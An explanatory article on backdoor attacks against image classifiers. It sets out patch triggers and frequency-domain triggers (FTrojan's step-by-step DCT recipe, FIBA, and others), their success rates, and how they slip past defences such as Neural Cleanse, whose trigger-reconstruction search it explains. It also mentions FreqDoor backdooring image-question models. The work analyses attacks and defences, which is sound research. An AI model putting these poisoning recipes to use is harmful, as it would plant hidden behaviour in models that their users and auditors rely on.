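# Backdoor defences that assume a spatial trigger, and what frequency-domain attacks show about them

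## Backdoors, patch triggers and the frequency view of an image

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data or weights so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort images into a fixed set of classes. Attackers usually want these classifiers to assign every image with the trigger to one class, called the target label.

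The best-known backdoor triggers are small patches of pixels, like stickers, and many defences look for such patches. Frequency-domain attacks instead alter a few of the wave patterns that add up to an image. This changes every pixel slightly, which causes trouble for those defences.

### A white square on a traffic sign

The textbook example of a backdoor comes from *Neural Cleanse*, a paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues on detecting backdoors. They trained a network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign from images 32 pixels on a side. To plant the backdoor, they picked a target label at random, stamped a white 4 by 4 pixel square into the bottom right corner of some training images, and changed the labels of those images to the target. Across their experiments, the altered images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Because the altered images show many kinds of sign, little except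 the square predicts their new label, so training pushes the network to rely on the square. The trained network assigned the target label to 97.40% of signs bearing the square. It classified 96.51% of unaltered signs correctly, against 96.83% for a network trained on clean data, a gap that few people would notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

The recipe comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its triggers for traffic signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of an American stop sign. All three worked, and with the yellow square the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. The team also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The white corner square is closer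 to their experiments on handwritten digits, where the trigger was one or a few bright pixels at the bottom right. Later papers that test "the BadNets trigger" usually mean the white square.

### Poisoned data and supplied models

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by poisoning training data, but their threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can access and do) allows a stronger attacker. The victim either outsources all of the training or downloads a finished network, and the malicious trainer may add images, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand. The victim's only check is to measure accuracy on held-out images that the attacker has not seen, and to reject the model if accuracy is too low. A backdoored network passes because the held-out images carry no trigger.

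A weaker attacker can only slip altered images into a dataset that the victim then uses for training. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021; a different team from *Neural Cleanse*) assumes this kind of attacker. Its attack, FTrojan, hides the trigger in an image's frequencies and needs access to part of the training data but not to the network's weights. A victim who trains on pictures scraped from the open internet is exposed to it.

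The difference mainly affects what a defender can examine. Someone who trains the network can search the training set for altered images and remove them. Someone who receives a finished network often has only the network and a modest set of correctly labelled clean images, as the Neural Cleanse team assumed. That person can't filter the training data, and retraining the last layers may not help. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs, and the new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on those with the trigger. Attackers can also insert backdoors without using the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes backdoors that attackers insert by editing a released model's weights, and some that become active when a single bit flips in memory.

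### Measuring an attack

The standard measures include the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Two others are clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target label.

Papers define attack success rate (ASR) differently. Abbasi and colleagues measure it over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten equally common classes, so a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% under this definition. The FTrojan paper counts only images wrongly classified as the target class, so the same network would score 0%. If a defence reduces ASR to about 10% on CIFAR-10, the backdoor may therefore be gone, depending on the definition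 used.

The remaining measure concerns the picture rather than the model. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses in decibels how close a triggered image is to the original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and 255 is the largest value of an 8-bit pixel. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. At 40 decibels the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and at 25 decibels it is about 14. The FTrojan paper reports 24.9 decibels for a white 4-by-4 square on traffic signs. The square covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, so the change is very roughly 116 levels inside the square and zero elsewhere. PSNR does not depend on where the changes are, so a faint haze over the whole picture and a bright dot in one corner can have the same score.

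### An image as a sum of waves

We can record a row of 32 pixels as 32 brightness values, or as 32 weights that specify how much of each of 32 fixed patterns to add together to reproduce the row. Pattern 0 is flat. Pattern 1 goes from light to dark once across the row, which is half a cosine wave. Pattern 2 completes one full wave, and so on up to pattern 31, which switches between light and dark at nearly every pixel. We can calculate either record from the other. The brightness values describe the row in the spatial domain, and the weights describe it in the frequency domain.

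For a whole image, each pattern is a vertical wave multiplied by a horizontal one. A 32-by-32 image therefore has 1,024 patterns and 1,024 weights, or coefficients. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates them. For an image of N by N pixels x(m,n), the coefficient for vertical frequency p and horizontal frequency q is

$$X(p,q)=\alpha(p)\,\alpha(q)\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)p}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)q}{2N}$$

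with α(0) = √(1/N) and α(p) = √(2/N) for every p above zero. The inverse rebuilds the pixels:

$$x(m,n)=\sum_{p=0}^{N-1}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}\alpha(p)\,\alpha(q)\,X(p,q)\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)p}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)q}{2N}$$

This is the standard form, given in the signal-processing lecture notes of Romberg and Davenport (2019) and the MathWorks manual page *Discrete Cosine Transform*. The constants α make the transform orthonormal, so each pattern has length one and the inner product of any two different patterns is zero.

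The transform is also linear, so the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to analyse triggers. Adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's. Conversely, an attacker who adds the same amount to the same coefficients of every image adds one fixed pixel pattern to every image, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping at black and white.

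Because the transform is orthonormal, it conserves energy (Parseval's theorem). The sum of the squared pixels equals the sum of the squared coefficients, and the same holds for any change to them. Raising a single coefficient of a 32-by-32 image by 32, with p and q both above zero, produces a total squared change of 1,024 spread over 1,024 pixels, so the typical pixel moves by one brightness level and none moves by more than two. Every pixel moves, because on a grid this size none of the cosines is exactly zero at a pixel. Putting the same energy into a 4-by-4 square would move each pixel there by eight levels and leave the rest unchanged. Likewise, a change to one pixel alters all 1,024 coefficients. Frequency-domain attacks depend on the fact that a change concentrated in one description of the image is spread out in the other.

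Neither of the two attack papers gives the orthonormal constants. The FTrojan paper has 2/√N where it should have √(2/N), which doubles every coefficient with both frequencies above zero. Zeng and colleagues give √(1/4N) and √(1/2N), the scaling factors in SciPy, the scientific library for Python, but leave out the factor of 2 that SciPy's formula puts in front of the sum in each dimension. This makes every coefficient a quarter of its orthonormal size. These are probably copying errors, but if the formulas are taken literally, a trigger of "magnitude 30" would be 15 in orthonormal units under the FTrojan formula and 120 under the other.

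### Where the frequencies sit, and what photographs contain

The coefficients are usually laid out in a grid the same size as the image. The top left corner, (0,0), holds the coefficient for the flat pattern, which records average brightness. The vertical wave gets faster as you move down the grid, and the horizontal wave gets faster as you move right. In a 32-by-32 grid, the low frequencies cluster at the top left and the high ones at the bottom right, ending at (31,31), whose pattern is a fine checkerboard. The FTrojan paper calls the band along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, which includes (15,15), the middle frequencies. These labels are a little rough, since (0,31) lies at the end of the middle band but its pattern is vertical stripes that alternate about as fast as pixels allow.

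Photographs contain very little in the bottom right of this grid. Colours mostly change gradually across a scene and sharp edges are scarce, as Zeng and colleagues note, so slow waves make up most of the image. Power, the squared size of a frequency component, is usually said to fall roughly as 1/f² as the frequency f rises. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives a fitted exponent of 2.46, so power is nearly 300 times lower at ten times the frequency. Vision scientists often quote smaller exponents because they measure amplitude, the square root of power. The average of about 1.2 cited in *Nature in motion* corresponds to 2.4 for power, close to the ImageNet figure.

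In the small images common in backdoor research, power also falls as frequency rises. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows this for the average power of CIFAR-10 images, and Zeng and colleagues found the same with the DCT over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023), the highest frequencies are almost negligible across several image datasets.

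The JPEG image format uses this by storing high-frequency coefficients coarsely. Romberg and Davenport kept only the 10 lowest-frequency coefficients of the 64 in each 8-by-8 block of a photograph and still had a good likeness. An attacker can hide a trigger in the high frequencies, because a small change to a coefficient there is hard for a person to see. The change can still be large compared with the coefficient's normal size, which may make it easy for a network to learn and also easy to find for a defender who checks the spectrum.

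### The spatial-domain assumption, in five parts

Researchers state the assumption behind patch-based defences in different ways. Zeng and colleagues write that methods for reconstructing a trigger often assume it was patched locally onto a clean image. The FTrojan team describes the usual trigger as small and concentrated in energy. Since different defences rely on different versions, it helps to split the assumption into claims that one can check separately for any given trigger:

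1. The trigger is small, in that it changes few pixels.
2. It lies in one region of the image.
3. It has the same pixels in every image.
4. It survives when someone overlays the image with other images.
5. Few neurons in the network carry it.

The white square fits all five comfortably. Other triggers fit some and not others.

*Neural Cleanse* argues that attackers want to escape notice, so they will keep the trigger much smaller than the change needed to push an ordinary image into another class. That is reasonable for stickers, but the method measures size by how many pixels the trigger covers, and an attacker could also escape notice by changing every pixel by one or two intensity levels. The assumption that the trigger sits in one region is separate, since a few altered pixels could be scattered across the image.

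Like a patch, a frequency trigger can be the same in every image. The FTrojan paper points out that its trigger, once chosen, amounts to fixed pixels with fixed values, which could even go on a near-transparent film over a real object. Because the frequency transform is linear, adding a fixed amount to chosen frequencies changes the pixels by the same amounts in every image. A white square replaces the original pixels, so their final values are identical across images, whereas an added wave makes only the change identical. Spreading a trigger across the image is a separate choice from varying it between images, as in the attacks Abbasi and colleagues describe, which train a second network to produce a new trigger for each input.

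Whether a trigger survives blending with a second photograph depends mainly on the trigger's strength. A bright square in the corner usually stays visible. If the trigger is a faint wave, the second photograph has its own content at the same frequencies, and because the Fourier transform is linear, that content adds to the trigger's. Photographs contain little at high frequencies, but the trigger may be weak too, so only an experiment can settle whether the backdoor still fires.

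The claim about neurons has the most direct evidence, all of it from patches. In their digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The team multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before the retraining on Swedish signs. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean ones. This is good evidence that the neurons carried the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a trigger spread over the whole image would also depend on a few neurons. The FTrojan team suggests that its trigger may affect a large number of neurons, but only as the probable reason one defence failed, and it didn't measure the neurons.

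Wang and colleagues end the FTrojan paper with a plan to design more robust defences that "go beyond the current assumption of backdoor attacks in the spatial domain".

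## How an attacker writes a trigger into an image's frequencies

FTrojan, by Wang and colleagues, is the easiest frequency-domain attack to follow step by step, and researchers still use it as a standard test case. *TCAP* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that take both images and text, includes it as one of five representative attacks, alongside the BadNets patch.

### FTrojan's five steps

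The attacker starts with an ordinary colour image, which stores a red, a green and a blue value (RGB) for every pixel, and does the following:

1. Convert the image from RGB to YUV, which describes the same colours with one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V). People notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness, so the attack leaves Y alone.
2. Cut U and V into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block. A CIFAR-10 photograph or a traffic sign is a single block, and a 224-by-224 photograph has 49.
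3. In every block, change the coefficients at (15,15) and (31,31) by a fixed amount, the magnitude. Wang and colleagues used 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. Apply the inverse DCT to turn U and V back into pixels.
5. Convert the result to RGB, the format that most image classifiers take.

The attacker applies these five steps to a small share of the training images, 5% in the main experiments, and relabels them. The same steps later add the trigger to any new image.

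Wang and colleagues use one band from the middle of the grid and one from the high end, as a compromise between surviving blur and staying invisible. Blurring an image removes its fastest waves, so a trigger at (31,31) alone would be easy to destroy. A slower wave survives blurring better but becomes visible sooner as the attacker strengthens it.

They print no formula for step 3. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, give the general form for attacks of this type, which in simplified notation is

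$$T(x)=D^{-1}\big(D(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here D is the DCT, and δ is a grid of numbers that is zero except at the chosen coefficients. For FTrojan, δ has two non-zero entries per block in each altered channel.

### The trigger in pixel levels

A magnitude of 30 sounds large on a scale of 0 to 255, but the inverse DCT spreads it over the whole block. Suppose the attacker adds 30 at both bands of one 32-by-32 channel. The constants α(p)α(q) come to 2/32, or 1/16, so the change to the pixel in row m and column n is

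$$t(m,n)=\frac{30}{16}\left[\cos\frac{15\pi(2m+1)}{64}\cos\frac{15\pi(2n+1)}{64}+\cos\frac{31\pi(2m+1)}{64}\cos\frac{31\pi(2n+1)}{64}\right]$$

A cosine never exceeds 1, so each band moves a pixel by at most 1.875 levels and the two together by at most 3.75. The typical change is smaller. Since the transform conserves energy, the squared pixel changes add up to 30² + 30² = 1,800. Spread over 1,024 pixels, that is about 1.76 per pixel, or a root mean square of 1.33 levels. The PSNR is then

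$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{1.76}\approx 45.7\ \text{dB}$$

Wang and colleagues tested a variant that puts the trigger directly into the red, green and blue channels, and report 45.7 decibels for it on CIFAR-10 and 45.8 on traffic signs. With a magnitude of 50, the same calculation gives 41.2 decibels, compared with the 41.3 they report on photographs of faces and 40.4 on ImageNet. Given this match, their code almost certainly used the standard orthonormal transform, because the misprinted constant in their DCT formula would have given about 51.7 decibels.

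The default version, which alters U and V, is less faint because converting U and V back to RGB enlarges the change. Its reported PSNR on small images is 40.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.3 levels. This figure is hard to check exactly because the conversion formulas in the paper's appendix seem to contain a sign error (they give a neutral grey a non-zero V value). Some pixels in the RGB variant change by less than half a level, and rounding erases those changes if the attacker saves the image with whole-number pixel values.

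### A fixed pattern added to every image

Linearity turns the attack into the addition of one fixed pattern of faint ripples:

$$D^{-1}\big(D(x)+\delta\big)=x+D^{-1}(\delta)$$

The conversions between RGB and YUV are also linear, so the same is true of the whole five-step procedure. An attacker can calculate the pattern once and reuse it. Wang and colleagues say this makes the attack fast enough for real-time use.

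FTrojan's trigger is therefore not a patch, but an attacker could still draw it pixel by pixel without using the DCT. *Checkerboard* (2026), for example, defines its checkerboard trigger directly in pixels. A perfect checkerboard on a 32-by-32 block has about two thirds of its energy in the coefficient (31,31), one of FTrojan's two bands. An older attack, SIG, adds a sinusoidal signal that leaves visible stripes in the image. Wang and colleagues measured it at about 25 decibels. FTrojan differs from SIG mainly in using higher-frequency, much weaker waves and placing them in the colour channels.

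FTrojan's trigger therefore violates the first two parts of the spatial-domain assumption, that the trigger covers few pixels and that it lies in one region. It keeps a version of the third, since the pixel change is the same in every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a weakness because a fixed spatial pattern is easy to detect. That overstates what the defences of the time could do, since several failed against FTrojan in Wang and colleagues' tests. It is fairer to say that a defender could look for such a pattern, since one search for a faint pattern shared by all triggered images could in principle recover the whole trigger.

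### Results on five datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10, a 16-class sample of ImageNet and photographs of 60 public figures (PubFig). The results below are for the default settings, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FTrojan | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
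| MNIST | 99.40% | 99.36% | 99.94% |
| GTSRB | 97.20% | 96.63% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet (16 classes) | 79.60% | 78.63% | 99.38% |
| PubFig | 89.50% | 88.62% | 99.83% |

They report that the default attack has an average ASR of 98.78% and lowers clean accuracy by 0.56 points. *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the 2022 conference version by Wang, Yao and colleagues, repeats both numbers. But these are averages over all 23 combinations of dataset and trigger setting they tried. The default setting alone has a higher average ASR, 99.67%, and a larger average fall in clean accuracy, 0.71 points.

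I would not put much weight on differences in clean accuracy of less than one percentage point, at least on the two datasets of large images, which have only 1,315 and 800 test images.

A separate test on the face photographs varied only how much of the image carried the trigger, and clean accuracy ranged from 81.38% to 94.38%. The unattacked network scored 89.50%, so training noise alone can change clean accuracy more than the attack does.

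The same test also shows how widely the trigger must spread. The large images have 49 blocks, and Wang and colleagues put the trigger into a random subset of them. With 4 blocks the backdoor mostly failed, with an ASR of 15.5% on ImageNet and 9.62% on faces. With 9 blocks, less than a fifth of the image, the ASR rose to 90.63% and 99.85%, so an attacker can leave most of a large image unchanged.

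FTrojan needs little poisoned data. ASR was high at a poisoning rate of 1% on GTSRB and at just 0.1% on CIFAR-10. Hammoud and Ghanem also ran FTrojan on CIFAR-10 with a different network and report an ASR between 99.10% and 100% at poisoning rates of 3% to 10%, with a PSNR of 41.0 decibels, so the main result does not depend on one team's code.

The comparison with older attacks is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 84.98% for the BadNets white square on traffic signs, well below the 97.40% that *Neural Cleanse* reports for a square of the same size on the same signs. The two studies used different poisoning rates and training, so FTrojan's lead over the square in ASR may reflect those settings more than the triggers. Its lead in PSNR, 40.9 decibels against 24.9, is much more reliable.

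### Which channels and which bands

Wang and colleagues also tried putting the trigger into red, green and blue instead of U and V, which lowered ASR to 92.05% on traffic signs and 95.99% on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because frequencies are "more messy" in RGB. A simpler explanation is that the RGB trigger is weaker, with a typical change of 1.3 levels compared with 2.3 for the UV trigger. They did not match the two triggers for strength, so the experiment can't separate the effect of channel from that of strength.

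They also write that the RGB version has lower fidelity, meaning that it looks less like the original. Their own measurements mostly show the opposite, with RGB having the higher PSNR on all four colour datasets. The case for U and V therefore depends on the claim that people see colour changes less well, which PSNR does not measure.

Adding the trigger to Y as well as U and V greatly reduced image quality, to 25.7 decibels on traffic signs and 21.3 on faces. A third channel with the same magnitude should lower quality by only a few decibels, so something else probably changed in that experiment, but the paper does not explain the drop.

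The choice of frequency band mattered more. In this test, Wang and colleagues placed the trigger at a single position in the grid and kept the magnitude at 30.

| Band | ASR on GTSRB | ASR on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,6) | 81.49% | 84.16% | 84.12% |
| (4,4) | 44.71% | 70.85% | 84.59% |
| (8,8) | 77.11% | 13.72% | 82.79% |
| (12,12) | 96.65% | 90.36% | 86.44% |
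| (20,20) | 95.21% | 99.71% | 85.95% |
| (28,28) | 98.73% | 99.94% | 86.95% |

The low bands give a lower ASR than the high ones and reduce clean accuracy more, by 2.5 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, where an unattacked network scores 87.12%. Results among the low bands are irregular, since (8,8) nearly fails on CIFAR-10 but does fairly well on traffic signs. The numbers look like single runs, but the gap between the low and high bands is too large for noise to explain. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so a shift of 30 is easily lost there but stands out at (28,28).

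Block size mainly affects how visible the trigger is. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the ASR stayed above 99.9%, but the PSNR fell from 40.9 to about 30 decibels. Conservation of energy explains the fall. Halving the side of a block puts four times as many blocks into the image, each with the same trigger energy, which should lower the PSNR by 6 decibels. The measured drops per halving on traffic signs were 4.7 and 5.8 decibels.

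### Poisoning without changing labels

Relabelled images can give an attacker away, because a person who checks the data may notice a truck labelled "ship". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can learn to classify those images from their ordinary content without learning the trigger.

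For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the trigger's magnitude from 30 to 50. Before adding the trigger, they also altered the images with projected gradient descent, an optimisation method that shifts pixels in the direction that most increases a classifier's error. This makes the ordinary content less useful for classification and the trigger more useful. The attack reached an ASR of 97.69% with a clean accuracy of 84.90%, a drop of about two points. The ASR was 53.33% with the middle band alone and 94.89% with the high band alone.

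### Triggers whose pixel change depends on the image

FTrojan adds a constant to each chosen coefficient, so every image gets the same ripples. Other frequency-domain attacks combine the trigger with the image's own coefficients, which makes the pixel change differ between images.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed such an attack for medical images. They use the Fourier transform, which describes each wave in an image by two numbers. The amplitude gives the wave's strength and the phase gives the position of its crests. Phase carries most of the information about where things are. FIBA keeps the phase of the original image and blends its amplitudes with those of a second picture, the trigger image:

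$$A'=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t & \text{at low frequencies}\\ A_x & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

A_x and A_t are the amplitudes of the original and the trigger image, and α is usually 0.15. The low-frequency window covers about a fifth of the spectrum in each direction, or 4% of all the waves. If P_x is the original phase, each Fourier coefficient inside the window changes by

$$\alpha\,(A_t-A_x)\,e^{iP_x}$$

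The size and position of the change FIBA makes depend on the original image, so no single pixel pattern describes the trigger. FIBA weakens a wave if it is stronger in the original image than in the trigger image, and strengthens it if it is weaker, without moving the wave's crests.

Keeping the phase matters most when a network has to label individual pixels. On kidney scans, Feng and colleagues tried to make a network mark tumour as healthy organ. FIBA succeeded on 71.44% of tumour pixels, against 58.99% for a white patch and 21.66% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. For classifying skin lesions, every attack they tried had a success rate above 99%, so FIBA had no advantage on that measure. For detecting artefacts in endoscopy video, FIBA reached 16.63%, against 16.32% for a simple blend of two pictures.

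At first, blending in the amplitudes of pictures other than the trigger image also activated the backdoor 83.05% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7.21% by also training on images blended with other pictures and labelled correctly.

FIBA also changes pixel values substantially. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) measured it at 19.4 decibels on CIFAR-10, less than half FTrojan's figure on a logarithmic scale. The images may still look natural, since a shift in overall tone is less conspicuous than a foreign object.

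Hammoud and Ghanem's own attack chooses its frequencies by asking which ones the network cares about. They assume a malicious trainer who knows the victim's network design and has the training data. The trainer first trains a clean network, then adds a weak wave of one frequency to a batch of images and records how many the network gets wrong. Repeating this for every frequency produces a map of the network's sensitivity, the Fourier heatmap. The trainer picks the most sensitive frequencies, about 10% of them for one common network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and overwrites them:

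$$F(x')=F(x)\odot(1-M)+A$$

F is the Fourier transform, M is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, A holds the new values, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Hammoud and Ghanem compare this to stamping a patch, but on frequencies instead of pixels. The chosen coefficients become identical in every image. The change this requires, A − M⊙F(x), depends on the original image x, so the pixel change varies from image to image.

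Choosing frequencies with the heatmap helps mainly when little of the data is poisoned. On ImageNet with 1% poisoning, the most sensitive frequencies gave an ASR of 87.74%, random frequencies gave 53.91% and 56.88% in two trials, and the least sensitive gave 22.58% and 0.31%. At 2% poisoning, one set of insensitive frequencies reached 92.81%, though only with a much more visible trigger. The attacker does not need exact knowledge of the network. Frequencies chosen for three other networks gave an ASR of 96.92% to 99.12% on ResNet18 with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

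Yue and colleagues also use overwriting, but they assume a weaker attacker who can alter the data but not the training process. They look for DCT coefficients that survive common filters and vary widely between images, because overwriting a variable coefficient changes the pixels differently in each image. They then set each one slightly above its average value. The attack works without changing labels, and also on networks that learn from unlabelled images, with an ASR above 90%. The drawback is again visibility, with an average PSNR of 24.11 decibels on CIFAR-10.

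| Attack | What the attacker does to the coefficients | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Adds a constant to two DCT coefficients per block | Same in every image |
| FIBA | Blends low-frequency Fourier amplitudes with another picture's | Depends on the image |
| Hammoud and Ghanem | Overwrites the Fourier coefficients the network is most sensitive to | Depends on the image |
| Yue and colleagues | Overwrites DCT coefficients that vary most between images | Depends on the image |

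Wang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) later applied FIBA's amplitude blending to models that answer questions about images in free text. The backdoored model writes a normal caption with the attacker's text inserted. On a captioning dataset, the ASR was 99.6%, 99.8% and 98.4% for three models. On question answering, it ranged from 79.6% to 99.6%. The FreqDoor attacker controls the model's training, which is a much stronger position than the FTrojan attacker's.

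### Why convolutional networks learn such faint signals

A convolutional network can pick up a ripple of one or two brightness levels partly because it slides small filters, often 3 pixels wide, across the whole image. Such a filter can detect neighbouring pixels that alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker, and it does so at many positions. The response at each position is tiny, but later layers can add the responses up.

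*Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) offers an explanation for why training favours these signals. The label of a clean image depends mostly on its low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, and networks tend to learn those first. Poisoned images show cats, trucks and birds but all have the same label, so their broad shapes no longer predict it. They share the change that the trigger makes to their frequency content, which the network memorises and ties to the target label.

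Rao and colleagues trained networks on images with only the low or only the high frequencies left in. The networks trained on high frequencies learned the poisoned images quickly and generalised well to new ones, but their performance on clean images stayed limited. Visible triggers still worked on the networks trained on low frequencies, but those networks struggled to learn invisible triggers, which barely change the low frequencies.

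They then used fixed random noise as the trigger and varied its strength. In the high frequencies, a strength of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate. In the low frequencies, the attack needed 0.8, about 13 times as much, and still did worse. However, if they cut the spectrum at a third of each axis, as in the filtered-image experiment, the high-frequency region has four times as many coefficients as the low-frequency one. That could explain a factor of about two in strength, but most of the gap would remain.

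Rao and colleagues say they prove that high frequencies are easier to exploit, and their experiments support this well for the networks they tested. The explanation that networks memorise a frequency distribution is more of an interpretation, because they measured what the networks could learn and did not examine their internal features. It does fit the results from other attacks: FTrojan's faint trigger does poorly in the low bands, while FIBA works there with a change many times larger. However, Qiao and colleagues used automated search to find faint low-frequency triggers that work.

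A white square patch has sharp edges, so it contains high frequencies as well as low ones. Rao and colleagues kept only the part of the square's change that lies in the quarter of the DCT grid where both the horizontal and vertical frequencies are above the halfway point. The resulting trigger is much harder to see. On CIFAR-10 its ASR was 99.82%, against 99.99% for the full square.

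## Defences that reconstruct a small trigger from the model

A backdoor's trigger is a change to an image that makes the classifier give it one particular label, whatever the image shows. A defender who has only the finished classifier can search for such a change. This search is called trigger inversion, and the best-known method is Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019). It is still in use. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained image models, applies a version of it to a new attack.

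### How Neural Cleanse searches

The search needs a general way to write down a trigger. Neural Cleanse uses

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the image with the trigger, i and j are the row and column of a pixel, and c is the colour channel. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much the pattern covers the original, from 0 for an unchanged pixel to 1 for one the pattern replaces. The white corner square fits this formula exactly, with a white pattern and a mask of 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 elsewhere.

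Attackers at the time used only masks of 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse allows values in between because its search adjusts the mask gradually, by following gradients. The defence can therefore represent triggers that are not patches, including very faint ones.

To check whether a label y_t is the target of a backdoor, the defender takes a set X of correctly labelled clean images and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ \ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{for } x\in X$$

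A is the formula above, f is the network, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives y_t a high probability. The last term is a weight λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. Without this term, the search could cover every image with a picture of the target class. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the network still classifies more than 99% of the clean images as y_t when the trigger is added.

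The defender repeats this for every label, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. A face recogniser with 1,283 labels needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all, and the full search on the largest models in the study would take an estimated 17 days at most. A faster version stops the search early, then finishes it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 picked at random. On the face recogniser, this took 1.3 hours and still found the infected label.

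The reasoning behind the method fits in one line:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\ \le\ |T_t|\ \ll\ \min_{i\neq t}\ \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

Here δ is the size of the smallest change that sends every image to a given label, and |T_t| is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger is one such change, so the smallest can't be bigger. The right-hand inequality depends on the guess that attackers keep their triggers small to escape notice.

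Clean networks have small universal triggers too. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker that can fool a network even if no one has tampered with the network. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. The defender has to show that one label's trigger is unusually small compared with those for other labels.

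### The outlier test

The searches produce one L1 norm per label. Neural Cleanse takes their median, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which a few extreme values barely affect. The anomaly index of a label is

$$\text{index}=\frac{\big|\,\lVert m\rVert_1-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

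The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse marks a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

The code that Wang and colleagues released comes with sample output for a backdoored traffic-sign network with 43 labels. The median norm is 64.47, the printed MAD is 13.24, and label 33 has the smallest norm, 16.12. The index is

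$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65$$

The printed MAD must already include the factor 1.4826, because multiplying by it again would give an index of 2.46. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any label on this network whose reconstructed trigger has a norm below about 38.

In the main experiments, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The reconstructed triggers were always smaller than the originals.

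| Network | L1 norm of the attacker's trigger | L1 norm of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Neural Cleanse was tested on six networks, four of them with BadNets backdoors. The other two have backdoors from a newer attack, which designs its trigger to activate particular neurons. In those two, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the original and appeared in a different part of the image, but it set off the same backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest mask that works, which may have little in common with the attacker's trigger. It can therefore detect a backdoor with a large trigger if the network also responds to a small one.

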